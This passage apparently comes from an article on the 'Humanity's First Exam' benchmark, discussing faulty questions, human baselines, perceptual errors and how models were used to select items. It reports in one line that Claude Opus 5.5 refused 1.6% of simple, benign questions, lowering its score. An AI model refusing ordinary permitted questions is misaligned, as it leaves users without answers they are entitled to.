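With so few failures, a handful of faulty questions can noticeably change the score. If five of those 11 came from different families and had faulty answers, correcting them would raise the model's family score by more than three points. The audit makes this less likely, as does a later check in which Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the models' wrong answers and judged only 3% of them potentially correct. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

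People did not take the stricter test, but they answered 90.8% of the final set of original questions correctly on a single try. Even that figure is inflated, because questions that fewer than three of the four people solved had already been removed. If a person's mistakes on the four members of a family were independent, 90.8% accuracy would mean getting all four right only 68% of the time. The best models' 86% is low for questions this simple, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people working without tools. Models and people do make different kinds of mistakes. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, while people were most accurate on the visual questions.

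Humanity's First Exam handles the fairness problem better than earlier filtered tests. None of the 18 ranked models was on the panel used to select the questions, and the panel included models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the selection did not depend on one company's mistakes. The selection is still not fully independent of the ranked models, which are successors to those on the panel. Kelly and colleagues also used the ranked models' answers in their audit and in deciding which variants to drop. They acknowledge that the questions were chosen because they expose blind spots, not sampled from everyday requests. A model with a single-try score of 97% therefore probably gets fewer than 3% of simple questions wrong in ordinary use.
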